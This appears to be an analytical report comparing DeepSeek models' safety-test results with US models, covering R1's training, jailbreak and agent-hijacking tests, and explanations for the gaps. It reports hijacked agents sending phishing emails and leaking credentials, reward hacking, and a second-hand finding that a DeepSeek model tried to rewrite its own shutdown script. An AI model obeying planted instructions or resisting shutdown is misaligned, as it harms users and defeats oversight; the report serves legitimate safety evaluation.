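# Why DeepSeek's models scored worse on safety tests: the competing explanations

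## DeepSeek's models and how safety gaps are measured

DeepSeek is a company in Hangzhou, China, that develops large language models and publishes most of them for anyone to download. Liang Wenfeng, who also runs the hedge fund High-Flyer, founded it in 2023. It became known worldwide in January 2025 with R1, a model that rivalled leading US systems on mathematics and coding problems. Within days, security researchers reported that R1 complied with harmful requests more often than its US competitors. Similar gaps, some of them very large, appeared in later tests of R1's successors, including tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI evaluation body within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The cause of the gaps is still disputed.

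### The models in order

DeepSeek's model names are confusing, and much of the argument depends on them. The V models began as general chat models. The R models were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Since V3.1, a single model has had both a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode, and the user chooses between them. The dates below follow the release list on DeepSeek's developer site (DeepSeek, 2026) and, for the official version of V4-Flash, DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026).

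| Date | Release | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | Chat model with 671 billion parameters |
| 20 January 2025 | R1, R1-Zero and the distilled R1 models | Two reasoning models on the same base as V3, plus smaller Llama and Qwen models |
| 25 March 2025 | V3-0324 | Update of V3 |
| 28 May 2025 | R1-0528 | Update of R1 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | First model with both modes; DeepSeek updated it on 22 September |
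| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | Experimental forerunner of V3.2 |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale | General model, and a variant for the hardest reasoning problems |
| 24 April 2026 | V4 preview: V4-Pro and V4-Flash | 1.6 trillion and 284 billion parameters |
| 31 July 2026 | V4-Flash, official version | Public beta on DeepSeek's programming interface |
| 13 August 2026 | V4-Pro, general release | Upgrade for work as an agent |
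| 10 September 2026 | V4.1-Flash | New architecture, 552 billion parameters |
| 17 October 2026 | V4.1-Flash-1017 | Update of V4.1-Flash, and the newest language model on the list in November 2026 |

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek made the distilled R1 models by fine-tuning existing open models from Meta (Llama) and Alibaba (Qwen) on outputs generated with R1. These models carry the R1 name but differ from R1 in base model, size and training history, so their safety scores should not be treated as scores for R1. Anyone who runs "R1" on a laptop is almost certainly running a distilled model, since the full model is far too large.

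### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the company's own paper, describes how R1 was trained. DeepSeek started with V3-Base, a model that had learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from 14.8 trillion tokens of text. A base model like this continues text, but it hasn't been trained in how to answer a user or when to decline a request.

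DeepSeek first used V3-Base to make R1-Zero, an experiment in reinforcement learning without any human-written examples. In reinforcement learning a model produces attempts, something scores them, and the training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For each question R1-Zero wrote 16 answers, and a program scored them by fixed rules. An accuracy reward went to answers that matched a known solution or, for code, passed a set of tests. A format reward went to answers that kept the chain of thought inside the required tags. The algorithm then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

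advantage = (reward of this answer − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0 (ignoring the format reward), the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training pushes the model towards whatever the four right answers had in common. The reward had no term for safety, and over 10,400 steps this training raised R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

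R1-Zero had obvious faults as a product. Its reasoning was hard to read, it mixed English and Chinese, and it was weak at writing and open-ended questions. R1 was the repaired version, and DeepSeek built it in four stages:

1. **A cold start.** DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of worked examples. R1-Zero supplied the raw reasoning, the company kept only correct and readable cases, and human annotators and a language model rewrote them in a conversational style.
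2. **Reinforcement learning on reasoning.** The rule-based rewards returned, with an extra reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language.
3. **Supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples.** DeepSeek had the model produce many answers, kept the good ones, and added material unrelated to reasoning, such as writing tasks. Some of that material came from the data it had already used to fine-tune V3.
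4. **A last round of reinforcement learning.** This one mixed the rule-based rewards with scores from two reward models, which are models trained to grade answers, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

The last stage ran for 1,700 steps and used the helpfulness and safety scores only in the final 400. Guo and colleagues explain that longer training against a reward model makes reward hacking more likely, where a model learns to score higher without getting better at the task. R1 was therefore explicitly rewarded for safety only briefly, late in training. Its refusals may also come partly from the fine-tuning data borrowed from V3, which may have included refusals.

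### V3 and R1 are siblings

Guo and colleagues state that R1 and R1-Zero both started from V3-Base. The chat model V3 also started from V3-Base, then went through its own supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. R1 did not start from the finished V3, so although V3 came out less than a month earlier, comparing the two is not a before-and-after test of reasoning training.

V3 and R1 are therefore unusually close sibling models. DeepSeek reused some of V3's fine-tuning data for R1. It also used V3 to help polish the cold-start examples and to judge the pairs of answers on which it trained the helpfulness grader. If V3 refuses a request that R1 answers, the reason could be the reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, but it could equally be the different mix of fine-tuning samples, a different amount of safety reward, or something in V3's own training that R1's training lacked.

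One of R1's intermediate versions would be a cleaner "before" model to compare with R1. The paper's table of scores for each version covers general knowledge, instruction following, coding and mathematics, but includes no safety test. R1-Zero is available to outsiders, but it is less useful for this comparison than it looks. It had no supervised fine-tuning and no safety reward, so it differs from R1 in nearly all the training that followed the base model.

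### Refusals, jailbreaks and hijacking

A refusal is a response in which a model declines a request. Developers train models to refuse requests for help with tasks such as building a weapon or writing malicious software. This report calls this trained tendency to refuse a model-level safeguard. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

Agent hijacking is a different failure from jailbreaking. An AI agent is a model that acts for a user with tools such as a browser or an email account, and it reads material written by strangers as it works. In a hijacking, someone hides instructions in that material to divert the agent from its user's task, for example to make it send private files to an outsider. Unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker, the user is the victim, and the request may contain nothing that looks harmful. A model that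 is good at refusing dangerous questions can still be easy to hijack, which is a reason to keep the two sets of results separate.

Testers usually report both as an attack success rate:

attack success rate = requests or scenarios in which the attack worked ÷ requests or scenarios tested

In a hypothetical test of 200 harmful requests, each combined with the same jailbreak, one model complies with 24 and another with 120. Their attack success rates are 12% and 60%, so the second model's rate is 48 percentage points higher, or five times as high. When the safer model's rate is close to zero, the multiple can be large even if the gap is small. For example, 12% is twelve times 1% but only 11 points higher.

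The formula leaves several choices to the tester. One is what counts as compliance, since a vague or useless answer could be counted either way. The number of attempts matters even more. If a single attempt succeeds 20% of the time and attempts are independent, at least one of ten attempts will succeed about 89% of the time. A tester who makes ten attempts per request and counts any success will therefore report a far higher rate than one who tries once, for the same model. Rates measured on plain harmful requests are also not comparable with rates measured under a jailbreak. Because of these differences, attack success rates from different tests should not be ranked together.

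### Running the weights and using the service

DeepSeek's main models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters. For instance, DeepSeek posts V4.1-Flash on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the permissive MIT licence. DeepSeek also offers the same models as a hosted service, through its app or programming interface (API), where it can add filters. These filters are system-level safeguards that may block a dangerous question before the model receives it or withhold an answer after the model has written it.

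The filters stay on the company's servers, so someone who runs the weights at home has only the refusals trained into the model. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that further fine-tuning can compromise even those. In their own tests, R1 had a moderate level of safety on its own, comparable to a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a superior level with the company's risk control system. DeepSeek was testing its own product, but the results do show that a safety test of "R1" can cover either the model alone or the model with that system.

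A model's safety results can differ widely depending on whether it is tested with its provider's guardrails. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the AI safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the guardrails and 12% of the time with them. These figures are second-hand and concern resistance to shutdown, not jailbreaking or hijacking.

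DeepSeek now makes the same distinction in its own rules. It published a risk policy in December 2026, and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reported that under this policy DeepSeek assesses downloadable models and hosted services separately and tests candidates for open release without the service's safeguards. Since November 2026 DeepSeek has also offered API developers safety checks they can turn on to screen inputs and outputs, and it requires these checks for apps open to the public. A test through the API therefore has to record whether the checks were on.

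Testers also have to record the date of each test. When DeepSeek (2026) announced the V4 preview in April, it was already routing requests for its older API names, "deepseek-chat" and "deepseek-reasoner", to V4-Flash. In September, DeepSeek (2026) said it would redirect requests for V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash until a V4.1-Pro was ready. Two testers could therefore use the same model name a month apart and measure different models. Downloaded weights do not have this problem, because a copy doesn't change.

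### Why a gap does not show its cause

Suppose a careful tester finds that, under a jailbreak, R1 complies with 60% of harmful requests and a model from OpenAI or Anthropic complies with 12% (these numbers are invented). DeepSeek differs from those companies in how it trained its models, how much money it had, whether it releases the weights, and which country's laws it must obey. Any one of these differences, or any combination of them, could explain the 48-point gap. Each explanation therefore has at least three confounds, which are other differences that could have produced the same result.

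Adding another closed US model or another thousand requests makes the estimate of the gap's size more certain but doesn't help identify its cause, because every new comparison contains the same set of differences between models. Identifying the cause requires pairs of models that differ in one respect and are otherwise similar, and such pairs are scarce. V3 and R1 share a developer, country and base model, which removes several confounds, but even they differ in more than reasoning training.

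People have proposed five explanations. They can all be true at once, and some overlap. For instance, regulation could partly explain why a company gave other risks little attention.

- **Training for reasoning.** Rewarding a model for correct answers may have weakened its tendency to refuse, or the long chain of thought may have given attacks more to work with.
- **Distillation.** Training on another model's outputs may pass on its skills without its refusals, whether US models taught DeepSeek's or R1 taught the smaller Llama and Qwen models.
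- **The developer's priorities.** DeepSeek may have put little effort into preventing misuse while it concentrated on capability and cost.
- **Chinese regulation.** The rules that DeepSeek has to satisfy may have directed its safety work towards political content and away from the harms that US testers measure.
- **The design of the tests.** Testers may have exaggerated the gap through their choice of attacks, scoring or opponents, for example by comparing bare weights with a hosted service that has filters.

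## What outside testers found from January 2025 to 2026

All five explanations have to account for the same fairly small body of test results. Security companies published the first results within days of R1's release. CAISI published a broader evaluation in September 2025, and the research group FAR.AI attacked V4-Pro in May 2026. These testers made different requests, put different amounts of effort into their attacks and chose different models for comparison. Most of them found DeepSeek's models weaker than leading US models, but the gap ranges from a few percentage points to more than eighty, and in some agent tests from 2026 an OpenAI model did as badly as DeepSeek's or worse.

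### Cisco's test of R1

Kela, a company that tracks cybercrime, gave one of the earliest warnings. On 27 January 2025, a week after R1 came out, it wrote that the model was "significantly more vulnerable" than ChatGPT and that Kela's researchers had jailbroken it in a wide range of scenarios, according to Fortune (2025). That statement did not include how often the attacks worked.

Four days later, Cisco, the network equipment company, reported an attack success rate from tests it ran with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. Cisco's team came from Robust Intelligence, an AI security firm it had recently bought. The researchers drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful behaviours in seven categories, including cybercrime, misinformation and illegal activities. An automated program then searched for a jailbreak for each request. The attack success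 rate was the share of requests for which the program found one, so a request counted as a successful attack even if the model had resisted earlier attempts.

The researchers set each model's temperature to 0. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is, and at 0 the same prompt should produce nearly the same answer every time. Software flagged the refusals, and people checked the jailbreaks. The assessment cost less than $50.

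SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* lists the six models. These are the rates from Cisco's chart, with the number of requests that each one implies:

| Model | Developer | Requests jailbroken, out of 50 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | 50 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 48 | 96% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 43 | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 32 | 64% |
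| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 18 | 36% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 13 | 26% |

Most headlines were about R1's 100% failure rate, but the rest of the table is less flattering to US developers than those headlines suggested. R1 failed on only two more requests than Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model, and seven more than GPT-4o. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* called Llama 3.1's score "equally alarming". OpenAI's two models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, were 60 points apart, compared with 14 for GPT-4o and R1. The model with the lowest failure rate, o1-preview, was the only other reasoning model in the test.

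### The causes Cisco suggested

Cisco went further than reporting a rate. It wrote that DeepSeek's cost-saving training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms", and it named three of them:

- **Reinforcement learning.** Cisco described this as rewarding a model for accurate intermediate steps as well as for correct final answers. DeepSeek's own paper describes something narrower, since R1's accuracy reward depended on the final answer.
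- **Chain-of-thought self-evaluation.** A model that writes out its reasoning can check its own work, notice a mistake and go back to try another approach.
- **Distillation.** Cisco explained this as a large model teaching smaller ones, and the example it gave was the 671-billion-parameter R1 teaching models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

Cisco's example of distillation is odd because R1 is the teacher in it, and teaching smaller models can't have changed R1 itself. Distillation could explain R1's score only if another model had taught R1, which Cisco's post doesn't claim.

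Cisco suggested this explanation, but its test could not have confirmed it, because the researchers compared six finished models from five developers. They had no version of R1 made without one of the three methods.

TweakTown's *DeepSeek AI found to be stunningly vulnerable to jailbreaking* quotes a different explanation that DJ Sampath, a Cisco vice-president, gave to Wired. He described a trade-off in which R1 may have been cheaper to build, but DeepSeek had perhaps not invested in working out what safety and security the model needed. His account implies that DeepSeek never built much of a safeguard, whereas in the blog post's explanation, training damaged safeguards that would otherwise have worked. Both explanations could be partly true, but they would call for different remedies.

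Dyos (2025) reported in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* that DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Cisco also had a commercial interest. In its post, it said the method resembled the one in its AI Defense product and advised companies to put third-party guardrails around their AI applications.

### Enkrypt AI's multiples

Figures from another vendor, Enkrypt AI, circulated at about the same time. The company sells red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points. For its *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025), it ran its own tool on R1 and compared the results with those for other models. It reported that R1 was 11 times as likely as o1 to produce harmful output and four times as vulnerable to generating insecure code. It also rated R1 four times as toxic as GPT-4o and three times as biased as Claude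 3 Opus.

These multiples are hard to interpret because Enkrypt's summary doesn't give the underlying rates. Eleven times o1's rate could mean 11% or 88%, depending on whether o1 produced harmful output 1% or 8% of the time.

The only rate in the summary is for bias. Enkrypt asked R1 to link qualities, jobs and other attributes to groups defined by religion, race, gender or health, and 83% of these attempts produced biased output. Enkrypt also found that R1 was about as biased as GPT-4o and o1, so the "three times" figure depends on comparing R1 with Claude 3 Opus.

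### Anthropic's questions about biological weapons

Anthropic, one of DeepSeek's US competitors, tested whether R1 could produce information about bioweapons that people can't find on Google or easily find in textbooks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that DeepSeek's model did worse than basically any other Anthropic had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against generating such information. He said he did not think the models of the day were literally dangerous in this way, but that models might become so later that year or the next.

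Amodei didn't say how many questions Anthropic had asked or how other models had scored. He also spent much of the interview arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, which is a good reason to want those numbers, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

In September, Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, answered written follow-up questions from members of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, to which he had testified. His answers, in *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025), describe a test of R1-0528. Anthropic gave the model 24 expert-level questions about biological weaponisation, all of which specialists had rated as "concerning". R1-0528 refused 4 of them, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12.

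R1-0528 therefore failed to refuse 20 of the 24 questions, or 83%, compared with 46% and 50% for the Claude models. The gap of 33 to 37 points is large, but Anthropic's own models still failed to refuse about half the questions. Clark's figures don't support the claim in Representative Haley Stevens's question to him that US models like Claude "consistently refuse those same requests".

Clark mentions no jailbreak in this test, so it probably measured how the models respond to plain questions, which makes it a different kind of evidence from Cisco's. Clark also told the committee that the R1 models did not have capabilities that would create materially new national security risks. He gave no direct explanation for the low number of refusals, but he noted that DeepSeek had published no policy requiring it to test its models for dangerous capabilities and had not disclosed what testing, if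 any, it did before release.

### Tests by research groups in 2025

Researchers without a competing product also tested DeepSeek's models in 2025, and some of them found smaller gaps. FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI safety, published its first results on 3 February, three days after Cisco. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso et al., 2025) mainly studied the largest distilled R1 model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, and compared it with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its benchmark, StrongREJECT, records whether a model refuses and, if it doesn't, how specific and convincing its harmful answer is.

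Without jailbreaks, all four models refused almost every harmful request. Gemini had the highest harmfulness score, at 6%. Murphy and colleagues then tried about a dozen jailbreaks on the same models and on the full R1. They concluded that R1 seemed "somewhat less robust" than the others, with an especially large difference on non-violent crimes such as fraud, vandalism and cybercrime. They also warned that the differences between models varied a lot between jailbreaks.

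Cisco reported that its attacks on R1 succeeded 100% of the time, while Murphy and colleagues found the model "somewhat less robust", even though both groups tested it within days of each other. Different scoring methods probably explain part of the gap. Cisco counted an attack as successful if its program found any jailbreak that worked for a given request. Murphy and colleagues scored each jailbreak separately, and many of the ones they tried were weak. On causes, they concluded only that reasoning alone doesn't make a model robust.

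In their main experiment, they fine-tuned the distilled R1 model and the three US models on harmful examples. Afterwards, every model scored above 80% for harmfulness and rarely refused, so whatever advantage the US models had at the start did not protect them against an attacker who could retrain them.

The safety chapter of *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an academic study of how R1 reasons, reports that R1 gave harmful responses to a substantial portion of unsafe prompts. R1 could also generate jailbreaks that worked on itself and on two smaller models, from Google and Meta. The authors found the harmful responses unsurprising because R1 had not had extensive safety training. They also saw some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than its sibling model, V3, which led them to ask whether reasoning training makes models less safe.

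*A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (June 2025) compares much smaller DeepSeek models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those sizes match the distilled R1 models, not R1 itself, and the GPT models were already old. The DeepSeek models complied with plain harmful requests 34% to 42% of the time, compared with 22% to 34% for GPT-3.5 and 21% for a June 2023 version of GPT-4.

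When the researchers used jailbreaks, the models' ranking depended on the jailbreak. Under one, the DeepSeek models complied with 33% to 40% of requests and the GPT-4 models with 13% to 19%. Under another, the largest DeepSeek model complied with 53%, GPT-4 Turbo with 58% and one version of GPT-3.5 with 63%. Larger DeepSeek models also tended to be more susceptible. The researchers said GPT-4's alignment, meaning its training to behave as its developer intended, protected it better than DeepSeek's measures protected its models.

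The plain-request figures are hard to reconcile with FAR.AI's results, in which the 70-billion-parameter distilled model refused nearly everything. The two groups tested models of different sizes and may well have defined refusal differently. Whatever the reason, a single figure for the distilled R1 models would be misleading.

### CAISI's evaluation in September 2025

The US government's results carried more official weight. On 30 September 2025 CAISI released an evaluation of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four US ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. All but gpt-oss, which is open-weight, were closed models. The evaluation covered 19 benchmarks and dealt with performance, cost and adoption as well as security. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced two main security results:

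- **Jailbreaking.** With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests. The US reference models responded to 8%.
- **Agent hijacking.** Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents running on US frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their user's task.

The jailbreaking gap is 86 points, compared with 74 for Cisco's largest gap, which was between R1 and o1-preview. NIST called R1-0528 DeepSeek's "most secure" model, so the other two presumably did no better. V3.1 was three months newer than R1-0528, so DeepSeek's latest model in the evaluation was not its safest.

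In an earlier post, CAISI described how it builds hijacking tests with AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates a workplace, a travel service, the messaging app Slack and a bank. The tester gives an agent simulated tools and a task, then checks whether a planted instruction can divert it. NIST didn't say in its announcement whether the DeepSeek tests used the same settings, but it did report that hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login credentials, all in simulation.

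"Twelve times as likely" has the same weakness as Enkrypt's multiples, since the announcement gives no rates for hijacking. Press accounts of the full evaluation include some rates. Ticong's (2025) *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives rates for jailbreaking and for the theft of two-factor codes, the one-time codes that protect a login. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* gives one for phishing.

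| What CAISI tested | DeepSeek | US models | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests, common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% | NIST |
| Harmful requests, public jailbreaks | 95% to 100% | 5% to 12% | Ticong |
| Hijacked agent tries to steal two-factor codes | 37% (R1) | 4% | Ticong |
| Hijacked agent sends phishing emails | 48% (V3.1) | 0% (leading US model) | Daily Security Review |

The lower three rows are second-hand and deserve some caution. Ticong also writes that CAISI ran every model from local weights, which can't be right for GPT-5 or Opus 4, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not released those weights. R1-0528's 94% falls just outside Ticong's range for DeepSeek, so the first two rows may describe different sets of requests. Still, all four rows show a difference in the same direction. DeepSeek's agents resisted more than half of the attacks in both hijacking rows, but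 its models complied with almost all jailbroken requests.

NIST did not explain either gap in its announcement, but it did frame the evaluation politically. CAISI carried out the evaluation in response to President Trump's AI Action Plan, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the announcement that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the US models did, which matters for the argument about regulation.

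The results aged quickly. DeepSeek had released V3.2-Exp the day before, and Tom's Hardware noted that the evaluation did not include V3.2.

### What testers found in V4

FAR.AI tested DeepSeek's models again less than three weeks after the V4 preview came out. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) gave V4-Pro high-risk requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. V4-Pro refused every time when they asked directly.

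They then tried three attacks. One succeeded 100% of the time and the other two 99.6%, and the success rate was at least 98% in every subject area. The attacks took between about 15 minutes and two and a half hours of an attacker's time. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, whereas some jailbreaks get a model to comply but leave its answers too poor to be of much use.

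The attack that succeeded every time had already been shared on social media for use against V3.2, and it worked on V4-Pro unchanged. Struppek and colleagues inferred that any updates DeepSeek had made to its safeguards had not fixed this publicly known weakness. They didn't say why DeepSeek had left it unfixed.

Unlike CAISI, Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's official API and tested no US model alongside V4-Pro. Their rates therefore apply to the hosted service as it ran in May 2026, six months before DeepSeek offered API developers its optional safety checks. The result is strong evidence that V4-Pro's safeguards were brittle, but it can't show how much better a US model would have done against the same three attacks.

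The drop from perfect refusal to almost none also shows how little a test of plain requests can reveal, since a tester who asked only the direct questions would have reported that V4-Pro's safeguards were flawless.

Much of the other official testing of V4-Pro measured what the model could do. In its May 2026 evaluation, CAISI (2026) estimated that V4-Pro's capabilities were about eight months behind the frontier and compared its cost with that of a US model, but did not test its safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured V4-Pro's skill at cyberattacks. *RealCLI* (2026) also tested ability, measuring how well 11 models, including V4-Pro's successor V4.1-Flash, work with people on command-line tasks.

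CAISI did include V4 in a set of safety tests two months later, as a comparison for a model from another Chinese developer, Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes these tests in more detail than the 2025 announcement did:

- **Hijacking.** Agents worked with simulated emails, calendars and documents in which CAISI had planted malicious instructions. There were four attacker tasks, and for each model CAISI used the most effective of 31 public attacks, which it chose on a separate set of scenarios beforehand.
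- **Cyber misuse.** Each model received 30 requests with a clearly stated malicious purpose, first plainly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.
- **Biology.** CAISI asked sensitive questions and scored how often and in how much detail each model answered, but not whether the answers were correct.

V4 complied with the biology questions more often than GLM-5.2 did. GLM-5.2 complied least often of the Chinese models, but still much more often than the US models. CAISI also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than the other open-weight models it tested. V4 was tested without added filters, while the US models had their usual ones, so these comparisons don't isolate the safeguards trained into each model.

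### Agent tests in which US models also failed

*LITMUS* (2026), an academic benchmark, tests whether attackers can get an agent to do harmful things in a real operating system. Attacks succeeded about 72% of the time overall when the agent ran on DeepSeek's V3.2. In one category of attack, the success rate was 97% for both V3.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, and 83% for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. That category shows no sign of a DeepSeek disadvantage. Its margins of error were wide, though, at 15 points either way for V4-Pro, so the result doesn't establish that V4-Pro is safer.

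*Beyond Direct Access* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison because it changed only the model and kept the agent software (OpenClaw), tools and settings the same. It studied resource hijacking, in which an attacker exploits the way an agent uses resources. Attacks succeeded 89.6% of the time with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 84.1% with V4-Pro and 82.8% with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max.

In this test, OpenAI's model did slightly worse than both Chinese ones, although the other US model, Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash, had a lower rate than V4-Pro. The researchers concluded that the weakness lay in how agents use resources and was not specific to any one model. Their result doesn't contradict CAISI's, because the attacks were different and CAISI's 2025 evaluation used earlier models. But it does mean that CAISI's factor of 12 applies to the hijacking attacks and models in that evaluation, and that "DeepSeek's agents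 are easier to hijack" is too broad a summary of the evidence.

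## The view that training for reasoning weakened the safeguards

Cisco named reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought reasoning among the possible causes of R1's score, and researchers have since tested both ideas. Reinforcement learning that rewards a model only for solving problems may make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Chain-of-thought reasoning may also weaken refusals when the finished model responds to a request. When a model without a chain of thought refuses, it usually does so in its first few words, while a reasoning model may write hundreds of words before it answers and find a reason to comply along the way.

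In January 2025, Parmar and Govindarajulu of Bosch's AIShield made an early version of the argument in *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models*. They objected mainly to DeepSeek's use of reinforcement learning to teach harmlessness, arguing that a model can learn to look safe to the grader and then fail on harmful requests unlike those in its training. They ran no experiments, and they argued that DeepSeek had taught safety badly, not that reasoning training had damaged it.

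### How a reward could override a refusal

Refusing to solve a mathematics problem never earns the reward. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, worked out what this kind of training does in an idealised case. They treat each response as following one of several paths, such as refusing or attempting an answer, and each path has some chance *g* of earning a reward of 1. The training also penalises the model for drifting away from its starting point, and β sets the strength of that penalty. The best the model can do under both pressures is:

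new probability of a path = old probability × exp(*g* ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model refuses a certain request 90% of the time, and that complying always earns the reward while refusing never does. The refusal rate falls to about 77% with β at 1, and to about 14% if the penalty is weakened by setting β to 0.25.

DeepSeek, though, gave its rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic, not for answering questions about weapons. If no response to a harmful request can earn a reward, *g* is zero for every path and Cho and colleagues' formula predicts no change. The explanation therefore depends on training in one subject affecting responses in another. This can happen because a neural network uses the same parameters for algebra and for a question about explosives. The formula treats each prompt separately, so it can't predict the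 size of this effect, which has to be measured in experiments.

### V3 against R1, and Llama against its distilled version

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared V3 with R1, and Meta's Llama 3.3 with R1-70b, the distilled model that DeepSeek made from Llama 3.3. It also tested o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Two of the researchers worked at Cisco, which partly funded the study.

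The table shows safety rates on four sets of harmful tasks. Higher is safer, the reverse of an attack success rate. AIR-Bench has 5,694 requests based on risks named in government regulations and company policies. The MITRE set contains requests for help with 377 cyberattack techniques, and the code interpreter set has 500 tasks that try to get a model to run malicious code. In the phishing test, the model had to deceive a victim played by another model in 200 conversations.

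| Model | Type | AIR-Bench | MITRE | Code interpreter | Phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | Chat | 38.8% | 14.6% | 82.2% | 0% |
| R1 | Reasoning | 51.6% | 7.4% | 49.6% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 | Chat | 52.9% | 27.1% | 70.4% | 4% |
| R1-70b | Reasoning | 46.0% | 22.3% | 43.2% | 0% |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 70.1% | 80.9% | 95.4% | 95% |

R1 scored about 13 points safer than V3 on AIR-Bench, the broad benchmark, but 7 points less safe on the MITRE requests and 33 points less safe on the code interpreter tasks. If reasoning training had weakened refusals in general, R1 should have done worse on AIR-Bench too. The training may instead have weakened refusals mainly on cyber tasks, which resemble the coding problems that R1 was rewarded for solving. This narrower explanation fits the results better, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test it.

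R1-70b scored lower than Llama 3.3 on all four sets. This pair is closer to a before-and-after test than V3 and R1, because Llama 3.3 already had its safety training when DeepSeek fine-tuned it. But DeepSeek trained R1-70b to reason by imitating R1's outputs, without reinforcement learning, so its lower scores can't show how reinforcement learning affected R1's safety.

Both reasoning models did badly on jailbreak tests, but they resisted somewhat better than their chat counterparts. On a set of 810 adversarial prompts, attacks succeeded 73.9% of the time against R1 and 84.6% against V3. The rates were 74.6% for R1-70b and 82.1% for Llama 3.3. Zhou and colleagues also found cases where the model's reasoning identified the danger. These results are a problem for this explanation, since Cisco and CAISI measured their large gaps under jailbreaks.

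The same study tested prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions that conflict with the model's own. When the user supplied these instructions directly, attacks worked 34.7% of the time on R1 and 26.5% on V3, and twice as often on R1-70b as on Llama 3.3. When the instructions arrived in outside material, as they do in agent hijacking, attacks worked about 61% of the time on both R1 and V3, and 58.2% of the time on both R1-70b and Llama 3.3. These tests used text rather than full agents, but they provide no evidence that reasoning training made DeepSeek's models easier to hijack.

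### Unsafe thinking and more useful answers

Zhou and colleagues also judged R1's chain of thought separately from its final answer. The thinking was less safe on every set they compared. On AIR-Bench its safety rate was 48.5%, against 51.6% for the answers, and on the code interpreter tasks 38.9%, against 49.6%. Sometimes the model produced harmful details in its thinking, flagged the problem at the end and then refused, so anyone who could read the thinking already had the details. In milder cases it moved to a safer topic early on but still mentioned some relevant information.

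Unsafe reasoning matters more for DeepSeek than for OpenAI because R1 shows users its chain of thought, whereas OpenAI kept o1's private. It is also hard to remove with ordinary training methods. *SAVeR$^2$* (November 2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, reports that standard reinforcement learning made final answers safe but consistently failed to make the reasoning before them safe.

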